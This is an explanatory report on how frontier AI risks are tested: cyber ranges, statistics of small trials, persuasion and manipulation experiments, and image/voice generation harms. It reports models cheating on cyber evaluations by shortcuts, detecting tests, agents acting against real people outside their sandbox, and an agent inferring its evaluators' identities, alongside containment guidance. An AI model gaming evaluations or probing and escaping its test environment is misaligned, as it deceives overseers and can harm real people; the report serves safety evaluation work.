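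Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the flag by a shortcut the designers overlooked, the run counts as a success but does not demonstrate the skill being tested. Evaluators check for this by reading the run transcripts, which can be enormous for a long attack. AISI has released a tool, Transect, to help people follow what an agent did. Some models also detect that they are being tested, which makes both good and bad results harder to trust.

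### Isolating the test

Elicitation produces the most dangerous version of a model, with safeguards off, attack tools available and an instruction to break in. In 2026 some models acted outside their test environments. During one AISI exercise with seven models and 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

In October, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on preventing and handling such incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies are the standards institute that houses CAISI, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency. "Super intelligence" is their term for advanced AI, and CAISI itself has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. For a cyber test, their main rules on isolation are:

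- Give the agent only the data, systems and tools that the task needs.
- Run the test on single-use infrastructure where possible, so that nothing from one run carries over to another.
- Block network access except to a short list of approved destinations, and send any traffic through a gateway that someone monitors.
- State the scope of the task and its limits in the agent's instructions.
- Close off ways for the agent to copy model weights or run a model where nobody is watching.
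- Have a fast way to stop the agent, and test it beforehand.

The agencies also advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the security controls. This is sensible in a cyber test, where the evaluators have chosen the model for this skill. Isolation also has to keep information about the evaluators from the agent. AISI once put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent worked out the organisation's name, pieced together a timeline of some of its research and inferred who one of the human operators was.

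An agent tested in strict isolation, with no internet access, may do worse than it would in a criminal's hands, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools. Evaluators can reduce the difference by copying reference material and common tools into the test environment beforehand.

### Comparing with people and existing tools

The most direct way to measure uplift is a trial in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with only the tools they already had. A raw success rate lacks this comparison. Such trials are slow, and their results can be out of date before publication because people's existing tools now include recently released models. The results also depend on the participants' skill, since a model may turn a novice into a competent attacker but barely help an expert. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still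 working out how to run such studies. It published a draft guide on 24 November 2026, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

A method that takes fewer resources is to measure tasks by how long a human expert needs for them and record the longest ones a model can complete alone. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI estimated this length doubled every 4.7 months with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and that the newest models in spring 2026 improved faster than that. The limit was a fortieth of the budget on the ranges, so the estimate applies to models given relatively few tokens. Expert hours also don't measure stealth or luck, which matter a great deal in a real break-in.

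Some tests have a built-in comparison with existing tools. The open-source projects in Anthropic's crash test come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests programs with random inputs to find bugs. When a model finds a serious flaw in one of these projects, years of automated testing have probably missed it.

The most important comparison for a release decision may be with models that anyone can download. If an open-weight model can already do the same thing, holding back a closed one prevents little harm. AISI found in July that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on its narrow tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise placed GLM-5.2, released in June, level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI cautioned that its comparison did not show whether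 open models would match the more recent jumps in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But in July Kimi K3, whose developer planned to release the weights within days, finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it three months earlier.

CAISI combines results from several benchmarks into one scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If a model solves a task 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 9 and solves it about 53% of the time. If the weaker model already solves a task 95% of the time, the same lead raises the success rate only to about 99.5%, which is one reason to compare models by odds rather than percentages.

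### What a few tries can show

Most range results rest on ten or twelve runs, which is too few to rule much out. Suppose a model attempts an attack 20 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

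(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The model could therefore succeed up to 13.9% of the time and still have failed every test. An attacker who tries 50 times at that rate will succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.139)^50 ≈ 0.9994

A test with no successes doesn't rule out an attacker who almost always gets in eventually. The upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate per attempt falls below 5% only after 59 failures in a row, and below 1% only after 299. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker with 50 tries has about a 40% chance of getting in. The Decoder put the cost of one attempt at The Last Ones between about $1 and $85, depending on the model. At the higher price, 299 attempts would cost about $25,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

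The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that one failure does not make the next more likely. In practice, the attacker's chances can be lower. If a patch has closed the only way in, every attempt will fail, and early failures may alert a network's security team. But an attacker can switch targets, and tries spread across thousands of companies are closer to independent.

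The same uncertainty applies to successes. For several 2026 results, the table gives the range of true success rates that fit the number of completed runs, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

| Model and month of report | Range | Runs completed successfully | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview (newer version), May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
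| Mythos Preview (newer version), May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3, July | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra, December | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The two versions of Mythos Preview were each run ten times on The Last Ones, and their ranges overlap too much to show whether the newer one was better. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did, and this makes an improvement more likely. The gap on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is too large to be due to chance.

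A benchmark of different tasks raises a further problem, because its tasks are a sample of those an attacker might face. The US standards institute distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and advises evaluators to calculate the two differently, ExecutiveGov reported. Kimi K3 scored zero out of 41 on ExploitBench, which is an exact result for those 41 flaws. If they are a fair sample of similar flaws, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 7% for the model's success rate on such flaws in general.

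### Tests that have become too easy

A test stops being informative about the best models once they all pass it. According to Rathod's (2026) summary of Anthropic's system card (a developer's published account of its own tests), Mythos Preview solved every challenge in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles, on the first attempt. Frontier models had fully solved AISI's basic tasks by February. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Not long before, the best models had produced complete exploits for only half the flaws. Models had already reached the maximum score on Zero Energy by the time AISI published its first results.

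If two models both score 100% on a test, it can't show which is more capable, how much more either could do, or whether the newer one is more dangerous. Evaluators therefore need some tasks that every current model fails. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes a test that leaves room for higher scores. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Working with OpenAI, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category, Elite.

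Even experts find it difficult to predict which tasks will be hard for a model. Irregular sorted the challenges into Easy, Medium and Hard by predicted difficulty, but the labels did not match two models' results. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% respectively. A developer who stops testing once a model fails at "Medium" could miss some of what it can do.

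### Simulated networks and defended ones

Even the hardest ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. The Last Ones has no defenders, no software that detects intruders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and its designers deliberately built in a route. AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

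Zero Energy removed some of those advantages, since it had better controls and no deliberately built attack route. But nobody was watching the network during the runs, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9. The model's safeguards were also off, so an ordinary customer could not simply have repeated the attack. The result is strong evidence that the model can find a way through a network without human help, but much weaker evidence that it could succeed against an organisation whose staff would notice an intruder in the first hour and disconnect the affected machines.

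Irregular's findings also suggest that defences still matter. GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. In one case it exploited a new flaw in a browser, but the testers had switched off the layer that normally confines such attacks, and a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. Its scores on attacking networks and exploiting flaws rose to 100%, but on evasion tasks it scored 52%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evasion is probably the most important skill when defenders are monitoring a system. Irregular nevertheless judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would test the effect of defences more directly.

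### What defenders gain

When a model finds a flaw in a test, the software's owner can fix it. GPT-6 Astra found flaws that Irregular is now reporting to the companies and projects responsible for the software. In a two-week defensive exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of AISI's own research platform. They found and fixed several mistakes, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

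Defenders have some advantages. They can give the model their source code and full access to their systems, and they can start before the software ships. But they have to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument, based on AISI's token results, that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for tokens, a defender has to spend more on finding them than attackers will spend on exploiting them. A bank can do that more easily than a rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains a free program that millions use.

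Finding flaws also helps only people who install the patches. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI therefore recommended conventional measures: prompt software updates, restricted access, secure configuration and thorough logging. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations after the Zero Energy results to reassess their resilience now.

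## Testing a model's power to persuade and manipulate

Testers need human volunteers to find out whether a model can change people's minds, whereas software can check whether it has broken into a test network. Persuasion tests are therefore more like clinical trials than hacking exercises, with recruited participants, control groups and ethics boards.

### True reasons, falsehood and manipulation

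Suppose a company instructs a chatbot to persuade customers to move their savings into a risky fund. The chatbot could present the fund's real returns and costs, invent a better record, or make customers feel guilty by suggesting that a good parent would already have invested. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls the honest approach rational persuasion, because the customer can examine the evidence and reject it. The paper defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and treats deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case. A model that repeats a wrong figure from its training data may not have deceived anyone in this sense, but it misinforms the customer just as much, so testers usually count false claims without trying to establish intent.

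Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also distinguish harm in the process of manipulation from harm in its outcome. They hold that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails. EU law puts more weight on the outcome, because Article 5 of the AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

A risk assessment should start by measuring the model's total effect on people, because anyone who misuses it will use whatever works. But patient teaching and deception could have the same total effect, so assessors also need to know how many of the model's claims are false and how often it uses manipulative tactics, with and without instructions to do so.

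### The standard experiment

Most researchers use much the same design:

1. They recruit people, usually through a website that pays for small tasks, and ask each to rate a statement, such as a policy proposal, from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree).
2. They assign each person at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. People in the treatment group chat with a model that has instructions to argue for one side. People in the control group chat with a model about something neutral.
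4. Everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.
5. Weeks or months later, the researchers ask the same people once more.

Without a control group, researchers could mistake the effect of a news story, or of answering the same question twice, for the effect of the model. The choice of control also determines what the experiment measures. Comparing the model with a neutral chat measures its whole effect, while comparing it with a leaflet that argues for the same side measures how much more it persuades people than the leaflet does.

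The number of participants depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose they want to detect a difference of 1 point between two models on a 100-point scale, and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real), each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² ≈ 9,800 people

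The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The sample size needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a 10-point effect takes only about 98 people per group. A small study can therefore show that a model persuades, but not that it persuades slightly better than last year's model. Researchers can reduce the sample size needed by adjusting for people's first ratings. If first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8, it falls by 64%, to about 3,500 per group.

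### Shifts in opinion, votes and money

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the experiments with 76,977 people that Bengio and colleagues tabulate. British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points towards its assigned side, compared with 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3. The researchers estimated that a model with the best combination of training and instructions would move people 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start 26.5 points.

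Opinions about candidates can be harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles to a short conversation with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. Americans probably already had firm views of both candidates, but Lin and colleagues still found larger effects than television-style video advertisements usually have.

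None of this shows that a model is better at persuasion than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly in 18,978 conversations, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best human persuaders. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

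| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it did not produce a statistically significant improvement. All the conversations were in writing, where a person can't use voice or presence, so the results may not apply to persuasion in person, such as on a doorstep or in a debating hall.

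In a further experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, whereas canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence. Effects on behaviour need to be tested separately from effects on opinion, because a technique that changes opinions may not move people to act. Earlier research found that conversations packed with information were less effective at prompting political action.

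Akbulut and colleagues tested both manipulation and persuasion in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence participants' views on public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while a control group read cards that argued for the same side. The model's advantage over the cards was largest in finance and smallest in health, and results in India usually differed from those in the two Western countries. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from testing political persuasion in Britain also holds for financial advice in India.

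When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, 30.3% of its replies on public policy used at least one. When they gave it only a goal and told it not to deceive, the share was still 8.8%. Yet on public policy the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's minds, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with smaller changes. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people.

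### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models are only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training compute made a model 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.

The same researchers also trained a second model to predict how far each reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the main model drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the most promising. This raised the effect of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a laptop, so a compute threshold would not cover it or models like it.

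The model's instructions also mattered. Telling it to argue with facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less effective. Giving the model people's initial views and, in some versions, details such as age and party helped surprisingly little, adding 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Other researchers have found larger gains from matching messages to personality, as Akbulut and colleagues note, so it remains unclear how much personal data helps.

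The best explanation so far for a model's persuasiveness is the number of factual claims it fits into a conversation. In the 2026 experiments, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The correlation does not explain why. The effects of individual claims may add up, more claims may raise the chance that one of them persuades the listener, or a large number of claims may simply make a case look strong.

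A developer that wants to know how persuasive a model can be therefore has to instruct it to use evidence, let it write at length and, ideally, train it to persuade. A test that only asks the ordinary product to be persuasive would underestimate the risk, just as a cyber test does when it allows the model too few tokens.

### What happens to accuracy

Models told to be persuasive mostly made true claims. Across the 2025 experiments, fact-checking software rated 81% of the claims accurate. The researchers had compared the software's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. But the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts and evidence.

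False claims do not seem to be what makes the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use invented information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. More likely, false claims appear because a model runs out of good evidence as it produces more claims. A safeguard that filtered out every false statement might therefore leave most of the persuasive power in place.

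Audiences are poor at spotting the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people thought the persuader had made things up (r = 0.05). Errors can also favour one side. In a commentary on the voter experiments, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to stay truthful.

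### How long the effect lasts

Much of the persuasive effect fades within a month. In the 2025 policy experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in Lin and colleagues' voter experiments, about a third remained after more than a month. The 2026 comparison with human experts had the longest follow-up. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

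One exception is the experiment on conspiracy theories that Bengio and colleagues cite, which found an effect that lasted two months. Another is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which reports an effect on moral judgements that was still present after two weeks. However, the study had only about 50 participants, and the result was barely significant after two outliers were removed.

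Persuasion that fades can still do harm if the persuader needs it to last only a short time. A fraudster needs the victim to believe the story only until the money has gone, and a party needs a voter's support only on polling day. A campaign to change a country's attitude to immigration, however, would have to keep talking to people because the effect fades.

### From paid conversations to everyday use

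These experiments guarantee several minutes of a person's attention, which a real persuader has to earn. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this matters. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones, which 3,160 recruits used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

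The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect only just distinguishable from zero, which would be less than 1 point on the scale in the worked example. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. The secret campaign shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up the policy. Four in ten people in the secret group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But people whose habits produced more openings were no more persuaded, so passing remarks may not persuade people much. People in the secret group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which would drive away a company's customers.

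This is good evidence against one threat, a company that quietly adds a political instruction to a popular assistant. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that is built to persuade and starts the conversation, as political campaigns already do by text message. Velez and colleagues also kept their instruction mild, did not train the model to persuade, and told participants that they were in a study.

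The lack of evidence about long relationships with chatbots is a bigger gap. Using a general assistant for twelve weeks is not much like confiding in a companion chatbot for a year, and Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings they did not test. Ethics rules also limit what researchers can test. They can ask volunteers to give up part of a small bonus for an imaginary supplement, but they can't try to persuade lonely people to give up their savings.

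### Automated judges and simulated people

Because trials with people are slow, developers also use models as judges or as simulated participants. A judge model can read thousands of conversations and mark each manipulative tactic. Akbulut and colleagues checked a judge model against human ratings of conversations about public policy, and used it only on that topic. Simulated participants are less reliable than judge models. When the researchers replaced human participants with a model, the rate of manipulative replies went up.

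xAI tested harmful manipulation in Grok 4.20 without any people at all, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). It used MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without using the word itself. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, and xAI concluded that it did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. But Grok 4.20 was also one of the models in the 2026 experiments whose combined effect on real people exceeded that of the champion debaters. Skill at tricking a small model into saying a word is evidently a poor guide to skill at changing a person's mind.

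### How developers treat the risk

OpenAI's first safety framework, preserved in AGORA, listed persuasion among four "Tracked Risk Categories". According to Fortune (2025), the company said at the time that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for tracking a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these persuasion fails, but the last is the most likely, since opinions usually shift slowly and can shift back. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It was still using the framework in September 2026, when it published its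 *Safety overview* (2026) with the release of GPT-6 Astra.

Five months later, Google DeepMind instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places the threshold at the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory and does not define it numerically. It also accepts that such harm develops slowly and that society can defend itself, but still concludes that the risk deserves tests, though not security measures that would hold back innovation much. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model was more effective than material made without AI but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it did not reach the threshold.

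Most of the evidence fits the view that the harm from persuasion builds slowly, but it does not support leaving persuasion untested. Researchers can measure how persuasive a model is, and the results have changed a good deal in two years. OpenAI's usage rules and investigations work best on accounts the company controls and take effect only once someone is misusing a model, so they can't show before release that a new model is much more persuasive than the last.

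In the EU, companies that have signed the code of practice, including OpenAI, have to assess harmful manipulation even if their own frameworks don't track it. This makes sense given the code's concern with large populations, because a shift of 1 point that hardly matters for one person could decide a close election. A company would find it hard to defend a codeword game between two models as the state-of-the-art evaluation that the AI Act requires, now that Google DeepMind has published the materials for trials with thousands of people.

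## Testing models that make images, video and voices

Companies that sell video generators want the output to look real, so realism is not a warning sign in the way that a high score in a cyber or persuasion test is. Testers therefore need to know what a model will make for a member of the public, and whether anyone can recognise the result as artificial afterwards.

### Four harms and the requests that test for them

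| Harm | What testers try | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Upload a volunteer's photograph and ask for a nude version, openly and in disguised wording | A realistic image of an identifiable person |
| Child abuse material | Indirect checks, because making the material is a crime | Signs that the model could produce it |
| Impersonation for fraud | Clone a volunteer's voice without showing proof of consent | A voice that relatives or a bank's voice check would accept |
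| False political or news footage | Ask for a named politician conceding an election | Footage that viewers believe and that carries no detectable mark |

The basic measure is the share of prohibited requests that succeed. Testers write hundreds of requests that the provider forbids, vary the wording, language and uploaded pictures, and grade the outputs. They leave the safeguards on to find out what an ordinary customer could get. They should also test open-weight models with the filters off.

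As in cyber tests, trying each request only once understates the risk. If a filter misses 1% of attempts, someone who tries 100 independent wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it.

Testers also need lawful requests that look similar to forbidden ones, such as a swimwear try-on or a medical illustration, to find out how often the filter blocks them by mistake. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1%, or 100,000, are prohibited. Its filter catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

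- Prohibited requests blocked: 0.99 × 100,000 = 99,000
- Prohibited requests let through: 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000
- Lawful requests blocked: 0.01 × 9,900,000 = 99,000

The filter blocks 198,000 requests, and half of those blocks are mistakes. If only 0.1% of requests were prohibited, the same filter would let 100 prohibited requests through, but 91% of its blocks would be mistakes. A provider that advertises a "99% accurate" filter has therefore said little about how many harmful images the filter misses or how many legitimate requests it blocks.

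A stricter filter usually misses fewer prohibited requests but wrongly refuses more legitimate ones. A provider might accept many wrongful refusals to prevent sexual images of real people, but fewer when the request is for political satire. By the same calculation as for cyberattacks, a filter would have to block 2,995 prohibited requests in a row for testers to conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000.

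### Resemblance to a real person

Testers can measure likeness with face-recognition software, which turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how close two lists are. They choose a cut-off at which photographs of two different people rarely match, then count how many generated faces match the target. Speaker-recognition software does the same for voices. It is also useful to test whether generated voices fool people who know the target, ideally over a phone line, because poor sound hides flaws that a studio recording would reveal.

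An image can still be harmful when it fails to match a real person's appearance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, explains in recital 12 that a depiction can count as realistic even if it does not fully match the person's actual voice or appearance. For example, a mediocre likeness of a pupil may be enough to identify them if it shows the right school uniform and has a name underneath.

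### Whether people can tell

A test of human perception has to include real clips, because someone who called everything fake would catch every fake. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real videos of people speaking in public and made 2,420 synthetic ones with seven recent models. Viewers called 52.6% of the synthetic videos fake, along with 24% of the real ones. If they had been guessing, the two rates would have been equal, so people can still tell the difference to some extent, despite the paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*. The best deepfake detectors performed close to chance, so a platform can't rely on software to do better.

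How a video is made also seems to affect whether people recognise it as AI-made. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 participants judged whether clips of films, historical scenes and nature were real or AI-made. They recognised 79% of the clips that animated a still image, 49% of those that extended real footage beyond its original frame, and 43% of those made from a text description alone. But they called 36% of the real clips AI-made, so they were only slightly more suspicious of text-to-video clips than of real ones. The AI-made clips came from three tools, so the gaps may partly reflect differences in the tools' quality. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, cites a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance at recognising AI-made images, audio and text.

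People are probably worse at spotting fakes in everyday life, when nobody has asked them to look. Mistaking real footage for fake also matters, because a politician caught on camera can more easily dismiss a genuine recording when viewers already doubt a quarter or a third of what they see.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A tool that generates media can mark its output with a watermark or a provenance record, which helps if people and detectors can't reliably recognise a fake. A watermark is a slight change to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. A provenance record is a signed note attached to the file that lists the tool that made the file and any later edits. The signature exposes any tampering with the note, but anyone can remove the whole note, and a screenshot doesn't include it.

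To test a watermark, evaluators generate many watermarked files and damage copies of them as ordinary use would. They crop and compress images, film a screen with a phone, or play a voice through a loudspeaker and record it again. Then they count how many watermarks the detector still finds, and how often it reports one in unmarked files.

A watermark detector's rates of false alarms and missed marks depend on each other. For example, a watermark might hide 64 bits (ones and zeros) in an image. In an unmarked image, each bit has a 50% chance of matching the expected pattern. If the detector requires at least 48 matches, it will wrongly flag about one unmarked image in 26,000. A platform that checks 100 million unmarked images a day would wrongly flag about 3,900 of them. The detector will still recognise a marked image if up to a quarter of its bits are wrong. But if heavy compression leaves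 each bit with only a 70% chance of being correct, the average copy will have about 45 matches, and most copies will pass as unmarked. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of these copies but cause more false alarms.

Evaluators should also test watermarks against deliberate attacks, such as having a second model redraw the image, or copying a watermark onto genuine footage to discredit it. With open weights, a user can often delete the step that adds the watermark. A missing watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a file is real, although one that survives is good evidence that the file is synthetic.

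### Legal limits on testing for child abuse material

Testers can usually get a model to write an exploit in a sandbox without breaking the law, but if they get a model to produce child sexual abuse material, they have created illegal material. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that most companies have therefore used indirect and imperfect methods. For example, a developer can search its training data for known abuse images, or check that a filter refuses a written request without running the generator. Neither check shows what the model would produce if the filter failed.

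The need for better tests is growing. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds child sexual abuse material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The growth rate in the factsheet implies a 2024 total of 13. The IWF then found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

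In the UK, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences, including those involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. The regulations can impose conditions and fees, and make breaching the conditions punishable by a fine. AISI expects the government to authorise a few organisations, such as developers and charities, and is helping to design rules to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

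Section 111 does not authorise anyone until the government makes regulations. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that Parliament must approve them. The government had apparently made none by early December 2026, so developers can't yet rely on the new defence.

The scheme is also optional. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC wants testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Her argument is strong, because careless developers are the least likely to apply for permission to test. But a duty to test would make sense only once there were enough authorised testers.

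In the EU, recital 13 of the Digital Omnibus recognises testing for compliance as a legitimate activity. But a legal defence for testers has to exist in national law, so whether a test is a crime may depend on the member state.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 divides disclosure duties between providers and deployers. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable and detectable form. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose deep fakes to the people who see or hear them. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, a notice that does not spoil the work is enough. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest,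 unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Under the Digital Omnibus, providers whose systems were already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty.

Independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice that sets out practical steps for compliance, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026 (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). However, under the amended Act, following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission may set binding common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

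The disclosure duty does not cover a private person who posts a deep fake for fun, because that person is not a deployer. A fraudster is unlikely to obey it. The provider's marking duty applies whoever the user is, so it is more likely to work against both, if the mark survives and someone checks for it.

### The EU ban on undressing tools

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, and those that make or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The Digital Omnibus added both bans to Article 5 months after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made sexual images of real people on a large scale.

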